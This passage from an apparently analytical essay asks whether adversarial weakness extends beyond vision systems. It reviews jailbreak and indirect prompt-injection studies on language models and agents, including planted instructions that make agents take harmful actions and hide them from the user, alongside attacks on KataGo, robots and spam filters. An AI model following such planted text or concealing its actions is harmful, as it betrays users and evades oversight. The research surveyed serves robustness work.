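Stronger automated searches soon produced text that got past models' safety training, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues recount in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). In 2023, images were easier to attack than text largely because attackers knew how to search for images that worked. The detector for malicious PDF files had similarly seemed safe until its developers tried a more suitable attack.

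A newer comparison found that attacks written by people were not consistently more effective with images than with text alone. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested four assistants on 363 scenarios involving illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Experienced testers wrote each scenario in two forms, one with text alone and one with text and an image. Translators then put them into Mexican Spanish. The table shows how often raters judged a response at least mildly harmful.

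| Assistant | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Overall, the attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with text alone and 24.4% with an image. Success rates differed much more between assistants than between text-only attacks and attacks with an image. The images contained part of the request in a form people could see, such as a picture of text, so the experiment did not repeat the 2023 test with optimised pixels.

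The relative vulnerability to text and image attacks can also change from one model to the next. On the English scenarios, GPT-4o failed 30.1% of the time with text alone and 8.4% with an image. Its successor, GPT-5, did better on text but worse on images. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), safety training is commonly strongest for text, so images, audio and video give attackers other ways in. The survey cites tests in which spoken harmful requests often succeeded. This suggests that developers have to secure each type of input separately, which is a different problem from a defect in machine vision.

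### Model size

If the weakness were a sign of immaturity, more capable models should be harder to attack. Howe and colleagues, including Adam Gleave and Tom Tseng from the Go experiments, tested this on Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

The researchers mostly turned the models into classifiers, because it is easier to tell when a classifier is wrong than when a chat reply is harmful. The six tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and deciding which of two replies was less harmful. The main attack searched for a short string to add to the end of a text. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly without the string.

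Larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Ordinary accuracy did not predict robustness well, since even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unaltered emails correctly.

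Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 of the attacked texts to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round required more.

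Model size also affected how well this protection carried over to new attacks. When the added string moved from the end of an email to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones lost much of theirs. When the string moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Jia and Liang's retrained reading program had failed similarly when the misleading sentence moved to the start of a paragraph.

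Howe and colleagues then estimated, for each model, the computation A an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate on spam after an amount D of adversarial training. The relation was roughly A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1 for every model. If s were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the adversarial training would only double the computation the attacker needed. So at any fixed model size, the attacker gains if both sides keep doubling their computation.

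However, larger models shifted the whole relation in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model with adversarial training would eventually take more resources than defending it. This is the study's best support for a version of the immaturity claim, but it depends on extrapolation and on developers training specifically for robustness.

The team's one test of chat models is consistent with these findings. Qwen2.5 models that had already received safety training became steadily harder to attack as model size increased. The researchers attributed this to the safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

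### Longer reasoning

Developers can also let a trained model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini against adversarial attacks. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and changed only how much the models reasoned.

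In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt. The adversary controlled that section and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed level of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the success rate rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to carry out the adversary's instruction. The results were similar when a model answered questions from a web page containing planted instructions.

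The team also asked forty people to look for ways around o1-preview's content policies, without telling them how long the model was reasoning. The team then tried the successful attacks at the other reasoning levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (shortest reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
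| Share of attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding an attack, but people still found one after about 23 attempts on average. The benefit was much smaller than in the mathematics tests, where the rules were clear.

Longer reasoning hardly helped when the policy was ambiguous. An automated attacker could often reword a harmful request until an informative answer no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the model's policies and the automatic grader rather than to a lack of robustness. It is usually easy to tell whether an image classifier has made a mistake, but even human judges may disagree about whether a chat assistant has.

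The experiments also included a version of o1 that accepts images. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard assistant, and on the unaltered originals. Since nobody had optimised the changes against o1, this was an easier test than the white-box attacks of 2023. A harder test used text models and let the adversary insert arbitrary vectors in place of words. Longer reasoning still helped in almost every task, but with enough of these vectors, the attack succeeded nearly every time.

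Reasoning also introduced new weaknesses. Some attacks fooled a model more easily by making it reason less, and o1-mini was more susceptible to this than o1-preview. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Other studies found that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when the attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made them less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argued that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, and supported this with tests that included white-box attacks on images.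 In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

Reasoning is therefore a partial defence for language models, much as search was for KataGo. These results count against the perception version of the claim, since models that reason in text can still fail, but its defenders were right to expect reasoning to help somewhat.

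### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Developers increasingly use assistants as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, browsing the web or operating a computer. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition, supported by AI companies and government institutes in the UK and the US, to attack such agents. An attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, usually, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

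The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly correlated with robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a highly capable model. The participants could see the whole conversation before the planted text, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Most of the models had their reasoning turned off.

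These rates are hard to compare with those from other tests because the competition counted every failed experiment as an attempt. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found an average success rate of 19.6% across 19 models, some several years old.

Figures for individual models also depend heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. The table takes its figures from VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's report on Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. Gray Swan, a security company, helped run the competition and has turned successful attacks into a benchmark.

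| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
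| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |

The 78.6% figure is for Opus 4.6 without additional safeguards, which reduced it to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts. The actual success rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others.

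The contrast between coding and graphical screens doesn't clearly support the weak form of the claim about machine vision. Agents that operate a screen often work from screenshots, but their tasks also differ from coding tasks, as do the places where an attacker can plant instructions. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 later resisted every attack in 129 scenarios for browser agents.

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement largely to further adversarial training against attacks generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. GPT-Red was used in these tests as well as in training, which may help explain why Astra's results on Gray Swan's benchmark were less impressive, although that benchmark also gave the attacker 15 attempts.

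OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better than its predecessor on most tests that combined text with images. Those tests, like the experiment by Ford and colleagues, used harmful requests rather than optimised pixels, so they do not show whether the attack that worked every time in 2023 would still work.

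The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer model as the older one. But the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Xander Davies of the institute said that more capable models tended to be only slightly more robust. Davies attributed the 40-fold difference to targeted investment, such as additional training and separate classifiers that screen for harmful exchanges. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

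Robustness in chat assistants has therefore come mainly from work on robustness and less from general ability. This counts against the immaturity version of the claim, though the experiments on model size suggest that such work is more effective in larger models. How much the work has achieved is also uncertain, because testers can use only the attacks they know about. OpenAI gave this warning about its tests of GPT-5.2, which came from the same collection of attacks as the model's training data. For its tests of Astra, OpenAI generated half of the fixed jailbreak prompts with an attacker not used in training.

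## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares image classifiers, the most studied case, with seven other groups of systems that researchers have attacked.

| Victim | Input | What the adversary does | Usual access | Ordinary strength | Do people make the same mistake? | Transfer | Repair so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Pixels, nearly continuous | Alters the picture | White-box | Close to people on some benchmarks | Slightly, or more when the changes are larger | Often | Adversarial training, up to a set size of change |
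| Spam filters | Words, discrete | Adds or replaces words | White-box, or test messages | Good enough to deploy | No, the reader still sees the offer | Word lists made without testing the filter work | Frequent retraining |
| Neural text models | Words or letters, discrete | Alters or adds text | White-box or gray-box | Below people at reading comprehension | Rarely, if the meaning survives | Good for added sentences, mixed for short triggers | Retraining, which fails when the attack changes |
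| Speech recognisers | Sound wave, nearly continuous | Alters the recording | White-box | Whisper gets over 98% of clean words right | Rarely | Poor for exact sentences, better between similar pretrained models | Adversarial training, which new kinds of attack evade |
| Atari agents | Screen pixels, nearly continuous | Alters what the agent observes | White-box | Best possible score at Pong | Untested | Partial, within one game | Retraining, which stops the same attack method |
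| Simulated robots | Joint positions, continuous | Makes legal movements | Black-box | Below people | Untested, but unlikely | Mixed | Retraining, which a new adversary beats |
| Go programs | Board position, discrete | Makes legal moves | Gray-box | Superhuman | No, amateurs avoid it | Weak for the trained adversary, good for its strategy | Three repairs, all beaten by new adversaries |
| Language models | Mostly text, discrete | Writes or plants text, or supplies an image | From white-box to ordinary use | Expert at some tasks | No direct comparison | Partial, between settings of one model | Adversarial training and screening, which reduce failures but don't end them |

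### The shared pattern

In every row, developers trained a system until it did well on typical inputs and then stopped changing it. Someone else then searched for inputs on which it did badly and found failures that ordinary testing had missed.

Ordinary testing misses these weaknesses, Goodfellow explained in 2018, because developers usually test a system on examples drawn independently from the same source as the training data. An attacker violates both conditions by choosing unusual inputs and repeating one that works. A mistake that is rare in testing can then occur every time. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial task on which a network's ordinary error rate was below 10⁻⁸, yet an adversary could reliably find its errors. A test on a million random inputs would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing one.

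Testing against more opponents doesn't necessarily help either. The victims in the robot experiments did well against a range of normal and random opponents, and the worst case would have been hard to find by hand, according to the researchers' post, which AIhub republished. The successful adversaries didn't look challenging to a person.

It also matters that the attacked system is no longer being trained. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a defender who moves second has a large advantage, because any fixed method of attack produces a particular kind of input, and the defender can train on samples of it. Goodfellow's example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted text meant to keep programs out of websites. The puzzle's designers, who are trying to fool the machine, have to choose their distortions first, and programs have been able to read such puzzles since 2013. In most of the cases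 in the table the defender moved first. Spam filters are the main exception, since their owners can keep retraining them.

The repairs also share a limit. They work best against the kind of attack used in training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, trained a language model against a second model that learned to write attacks. The defence was designed mainly for readable prompts. After retraining, the success rates of two published methods that produce such prompts fell from 45% and 49% to 7% and 10%. A third method's success rate fell only from 62% to 25%.

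The cases differ most in how an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail. An attacker can change pixels and sound waves in small steps along a gradient, so an attack on an image may take a single gradient computation. Words and Go stones don't allow small steps, and the search for KataGo's weakness took thousands of GPU-days. Discrete inputs increased the computation attacks needed, but didn't prevent them.

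### A verdict on each narrow version

The claim that only vision systems have this weakness is false. Spam filters are the strongest counterexample, because they process words and researchers had defeated them before the work on image networks began. Images were easier to attack than text in the open systems that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2023, but that only shows that attacks on text were harder to find, and people who attack current assistants do about as well with text alone. Attackers can also alter sound as freely as pixels.

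KataGo is the strongest evidence against the perception version of the claim, because it receives the exact position and plans ahead. The robots are the next strongest, since a victim fell over when it could see its opponent but played well when blindfolded. KataGo's network does judge positions at a glance, and its search relies on those judgements, which fairly describes how it loses and explains why deeper search helps. A defender of the claim could call this perception, but the word would then cover any quick learned judgement, whether of a photograph, a paragraph or a board, and nearly every system in the table depends on one. The claim is worth keeping only as a prediction that systems which check their judgements by explicit calculation are harder to beat. Go programs and reasoning language models both support this, though attackers still beat them.

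KataGo is also the best evidence against the immaturity version. A match in July 2026 shows how strong such programs are in ordinary play. Shin Jinseo received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. After losing the first game badly, he thought winning even one would be hard. But Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had earlier beaten a KataGo-based program after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

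Ke Jie, who lost all three games of a match against AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that a person could beat the best programs by playing like a fool, and would have beaten AlphaGo that way (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The 凤凰网 report mentions no games that Ke won like this, and he was describing other people's research, so his remark is weak evidence about AlphaGo or the newest networks.

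If the threshold in the immaturity version of the claim is being better than people in ordinary use, KataGo is a counterexample. A defender can set the threshold higher, since more search did make KataGo harder to beat, but unless the defender names that threshold, no result could count against the claim.

### How independent the evidence is

The eight rows of the table are not independent evidence for the general reading, because nearly all the victims are neural networks, most of them trained by gradient descent on an average score. Some evidence comes from outside this group. The early spam filters had no hidden layers, and Goodfellow noted that attacks often transfer to support vector machines and decision trees, which are not neural networks.

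The attacks are also related. Those on Atari agents and on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech adapted methods from work on images. Wang and colleagues described their Go attack as a hybrid of the robot attack and AlphaZero's training method, and Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis worked on both attacks. Some writers have applied conclusions from one field to another without a new test. Researchers in computer vision had found that adversarial inputs are harder to detect than people had believed, and the review *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* called it "safe to assume" that this also holds for reinforcement learning.

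Shared tools make each new case weaker evidence, though each failure is still real. Suppose each of five results is twice as likely under the general reading as under a narrow one. Together they favour the general reading by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, if they are independent, but by only 2 to 1 if they are the same result obtained five times. A result that is equally likely under both readings favours neither.

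Speech recognisers and pixel-based agents are weaker evidence against the claim than the robots and KataGo, because the perception version of the claim predicts that they would fail. The vision version also predicts that pixel-based agents would fail. The robots and KataGo failed even though the perception version predicts that they would be safe.

Unfortunately, the two most informative cases, control and Go, are also very similar. In both, researchers froze an agent trained by self-play and trained an adversary against it. The robots were below human level, so they may have been vulnerable because they were weak. Tseng and colleagues describe the search for a flaw in KataGo as an attempt to settle this question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable and call for tests on strong systems in other games.

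Others have provided some independent support. Timbers and colleagues beat a copy of AlphaZero, though with a similar method, and Go players have reproduced the ring attack by hand. Samvelyan's search for weaknesses in a football agent differs more because it uses no gradients and trains no adversary. It is therefore faster than the attacks on Go programs, and it doesn't depend on the victim's design.

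The evidence therefore comes from about three lines of work. In the first, people ranging from spammers to testers of chat assistants reword messages by hand. The second uses gradients to attack networks that process images, sound or text. The third trains adversaries by reinforcement learning. Similar results from three lines of work are good evidence of a general weakness, but much weaker evidence than eight separate lines would provide.

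### Different meanings of "adversarial"

An imperceptible change to a photograph, an email padded with extra words and a lost game of Go are very different things. One objection to pooling the cases is that only a loose word connects them. Gilmer and colleagues dealt with this by sorting attacks according to what limits the attacker:

| Type of attack | What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
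| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input so that nobody can tell | A sound hidden by masking comes close |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input but keep its content | Pirates crop a boxing broadcast to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that seems genuine | An advertisement contains a hidden voice command |
| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries a particular message or function | A spam email still has to advertise something |
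| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone |

A Go adversary fits best in the last row, because it may play any legal move. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product where the first kind of attack mattered most, although most papers on defences assumed it. In *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018), contributor Dan H called their paper the best of the year and treated work on tiny changes as a simplified version of the real problem. If that is right, imperceptible changes are a special case, and their absence from Go or email is no reason to leave those cases out.

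In each case an adversary causes a mistake, but a mistake is not always easy to identify. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that altered images that fool the most robust networks often fool people too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reported something similar for one defence, even when no pixel changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. If the picture now looks like something else, a network that gives it a new label may be right. Critics of synonym attacks on text made the same point.

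This problem hardly affects the cases that matter most here. The rules of Go determine who has lost, a robot that falls over has failed, and a filter that delivers an advertisement has let spam through. Still, the objection limits what the pooled cases can prove. They support the claim that searches find severe, repeatable failures in many kinds of learned system, but they don't show that a misclassified panda and a captured ring of stones have the same cause.

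### Attacks that nobody published

Researchers publish successful attacks more readily than failed ones. Eight published successes could come from eight attempts or from eighty, so the cases can't show what share of systems are vulnerable. This matters less for the narrow readings, because one sound counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim such as "systems that plan are safe".

The published record also contains more failed attacks than one might expect. Adversaries failed against four-legged sumo robots, and more than 17,000 adversarial recordings failed to transfer between copies of one speech recogniser. But these failures appeared in papers that also reported successes. A team that attacked a strong system for a year without success might never publish a paper.

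Published results have also favoured defenders. Gilmer and colleagues reported that by 2018, later attacks had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than first claimed. They suggested that if a defence seems to resist an attacker with full access better than one with limited access, the test was probably faulty, because an attacker with full access can use any attack that the other can.

The best protection against selective publication is to choose the systems before attacking them and to report every result. The 2026 competition to attack AI agents came close to this, and all 13 models failed at least sometimes, so selective publication can't explain why vulnerability seems so common in language models. No comparable survey covers game-playing programs or robots.

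### Why having a worst case is not enough

It may seem trivial that an adversary can find an error in a system that sometimes errs. Gilmer and colleagues argued this about image defences, noting that an attacker can try ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, and that a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. They collected pictures that users of a phone app called Not Hotdog had posted after fooling it, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users needed no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers also drew random lines across handwritten digits and fed them to the best-defended digit classifier of the time, which made a mistake after a median of six tries.

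Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument and set out an alternative view in the same paper. Goodfellow argued that, for security, the total number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, shared between models and repeatable. An attacker using the fast gradient sign method knows exactly where to look. The method picks out a set of inputs so small that its mathematical volume is zero, but for most undefended models those inputs very probably contain an error.

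Wang and colleagues took the same approach to Go. They assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, because nobody can compute perfect play, so they focused on how hard those weaknesses were to find.

The cases are far from trivial, but they differ in how hard the attacks were to carry out and how badly the systems failed. Spammers could defeat filters with a word list that took almost no effort to obtain, and the robots' adversaries needed little training. The ring attack on KataGo took a lot of computation to find, but people could then use it without any more. In all three cases, the systems made serious mistakes that a person would easily have avoided. The synonym attacks on BERT were the weakest, since they rarely worked under strict limits on how much the meaning could change.

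This standard also makes the general reading falsifiable. The reading would be false for a system if finding a failure took more computation than building the system, or if the failures were no worse than its everyday errors, even though the system would still have a worst case.

### People as victims

Altered images can mislead people too, although these comparisons treat people as a fixed standard. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten networks an added layer that imitated the blurring of the eye, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. They changed pixel values by up to 40 out of 255 and showed each picture to volunteers for about 63 milliseconds.

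In one condition, the 38 volunteers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. They chose the attackers' target more often than chance. When the correct answer was available, the alterations caused more errors than the same alterations applied upside down, so reduced image quality alone did not explain the effect. People with unlimited viewing time generally were not fooled.

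Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes. They showed people two versions of one picture, such as an omelette, each altered towards a different category, and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the same version as the networks 52% of the time, and a network not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

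The two papers are not fully independent, because they share several authors and appear to share an experiment. The first experiment in the 2023 paper has the same number of volunteers, in total and in each group, as the 2018 study. The 2023 paper's later experiments used hundreds of new participants. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the co-author Sohl-Dickstein presented the effect as a reason to worry about AI that manipulates people, but a shift of two percentage points in a forced choice is weak evidence for that.

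*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports larger effects on people, using changes built with networks that had undergone adversarial training. About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture, and people chose the attackers' category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes built with ordinary networks hardly affected people. But the allowed change averaged about 0.08 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the smallest change in the other 2023 study, and the effect was much the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds. It is therefore unclear whether the changes fooled people or turned the pictures into pictures of something else.

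Researchers also disagree about how similar human and machine errors are. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict the label a machine would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and found that the agreement fell almost to chance under tighter controls.

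Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other people matched a person's choice about 85% of the time. The classifiers' rates had to average 50%, because each person's choice agreed with exactly one of them. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers and people therefore share some sensitivities but make different mistakes.

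The human evidence contradicts the narrow readings' assumption that only machines have the weakness. It could still support the view that the weakness is specific to vision, because all these experiments used pictures and vision may be hard for both brains and machines. But the difficulty of vision wouldn't explain why spam filters or KataGo fail.

The evidence for the general reading is mixed. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in images, as we would expect if the weakness came from learning rather than a quirk of one design. But the gap between 52% and 85.3% suggests that a system can perform well on average without failing so badly under small changes. The general reading is therefore more plausible as a claim about current training methods than about everything that learns.

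Even that gap may exaggerate how robust people are. The attackers had no gradient for a human brain, so they built every picture against networks and hoped it would also fool people. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether people with enough time are more robust or whether attacks transfer badly between such different systems. The same caution applies to Go. Amateurs avoid the trap that catches KataGo, but nobody has been able to train an attack against a fixed copy of a human professional.

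## Whether vulnerability across domains is evidence of misalignment

Attackers have made systems fail in text, speech, control, Go and conversation, so the weakness is not specific to vision. Some writers also conclude from these cases that machine learning tends to produce systems that have not learned what their makers intended. This differs from the usual meaning of misalignment, which is that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not want. Like a lock that can be opened with a bent hairpin, a system can be vulnerable without having a wrong goal.

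An argument that starts from vulnerability and ends at misalignment needs four premises:

1. The errors show that the system learned something different from what its developers wanted, and not just a rough version of it.
2. The difference affects what some system aims at, and not just how well it judges its situation.
3. Something will search for the inputs on which the difference matters, even if no hostile person does.
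4. The difference will persist as systems become more capable.

The evidence on whether these flaws persist is mixed. KataGo still had its flaw after it surpassed the best human players, but developers of language models have made known attacks succeed much less often by working on the problem directly. Whether the other premises hold depends on what each system learned and what people use it for.

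### KataGo's goal and KataGo's judgement

KataGo is a good test case because both its training and its search favour winning, so its goal is not in doubt. Wang and colleagues describe their adversaries as tricking it into serious blunders. In the ring games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until shortly before the capture, whereas a program with some other goal would have estimated the danger correctly and let the ring be captured anyway.

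Deeper search often found winning moves that KataGo had missed, which is also what we would expect if its judgement was at fault and its goal was sound. KataGo is therefore a counterexample to the direct inference that a system has the wrong goal because an adversary can beat it.

Whether KataGo learned the wrong concept is a separate question. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been "utterly certain" that strong Go programs had a robust grasp of liberties and of living and dead groups, since Go has few concepts and these are basic. It treats the result as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. If that hypothesis is true, people can expect an AI system to share many human concepts, which would make it easier to specify what they want.

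In the discussion of the essay, David Wu explained the ring flaw by suggesting that KataGo had learned a simpler substitute for the concept of liberties. The substitute adds up counts from stone to stone instead of counting the different empty points next to the whole group. Both methods give six for two adjacent stones in open space, but they give different counts when a group forms a large loop.

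One commenter called this a "pretty big strike" against the hypothesis, because training had produced a concept very close to the right one but distinct from it. Another thought it fairer to say that KataGo had almost learned the right concept, and that training for robustness would probably bring it closer. The essay's author thought the answer depended on how many such errors there were. One or two bugs would not be so bad, but an endless supply would be "very worrying". Later repairs favour the second possibility, since retrained programs lost to new kinds of ring and one lost to a trick involving the superko rule. Even so, these errors are mistaken concepts in programs that still play to win.

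### What image classifiers learn

The case that a system learned something unintended is stronger for image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes training a classifier only on altered, mislabeled pictures. A picture of a bird, for example, might be labeled "bicycle" after an attack had made another network classify it as a bicycle. The new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs, so the faint patterns the attack added must be real clues to what a picture shows, although people don't notice them. On this account, the classifier did what its training rewarded, and the training never required it to use the features people use.

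Participants in a 2024 online discussion disagreed about how much adversarial images matter. One argued that such errors are to be expected because an image classifier is raw perception, with no step for reflecting on a first impression and correcting it. This participant added that classifiers are biased towards learning different features from human vision, so they make different mistakes, but that the two become more alike as models grow. Another thought the errors showed that machine-learning systems fail, by default, to learn what people want, and suspected that adversarial training only patches the symptoms.

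They also argued about a test of whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. People rely on shape 96% of the time, and a very large vision transformer had reached 87%, well above earlier models. The first participant attributed the improvement to scale. The second suspected that researchers had also been deliberately working towards that benchmark. The second added that a solution might come too late for the first very powerful systems if it took a decade or more.

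The raw-perception view explains why a classifier fails so easily, but it can't fully explain failures in other domains. KataGo can check its initial evaluations by searching ahead, and some language models reason before they answer. Search and reasoning reduced errors, but attackers still succeeded.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how far a classifier's categories differ from people's. They describe adversarial examples as misalignment "at the level of perception". For a category c, they considered every picture x that a network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

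{x ∈ [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of pixel values in a picture. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the network's gradient until its confidence passed 90%. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. One of their two measures was the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where each λⱼ is the variance in one direction. If pictures vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

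| Network | Pixel values per picture | Dimension of real photographs in a category | Dimension of pictures the network puts in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | About 10 | About 3,060 |
| Most robust classifiers, small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | About 10 | About 250 |
| Standard classifier, larger pictures (ImageNet) | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 130,000 |
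| CLIP, which matches pictures to captions | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 135,000 |

For CLIP, the researchers replaced the 90% confidence threshold with a threshold for how well a picture matched a caption. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

These gaps are larger than they look, because the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction allowed ten distinguishable values, 10 directions would allow 10¹⁰ pictures and 3,060 would allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large passes close to every picture, so a small change can move a picture of a dog into the "cat" set. In a simplified model with 3,072 pixel values, the average squared distance between two random pictures is 512. The average squared distance from a random picture to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's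 dimension rose from very low to the maximum.

They then compared 18 classifiers of small pictures. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional categories, and random pictures lay further from those categories, as expected from the argument. Most samples from the networks' categories looked like noise to a person. The search from noise produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer only in the most robust networks, and only for a few of their lowest-dimensional categories.

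None of these networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its categories, so the correlation does not show that doing so would make a network robust. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers used only real photographs to represent what people call a cat. People would also accept drawings and grainy pictures, and nobody can run the same gradient search on a human brain. The networks' samples began as noise and may have kept much of its variety.

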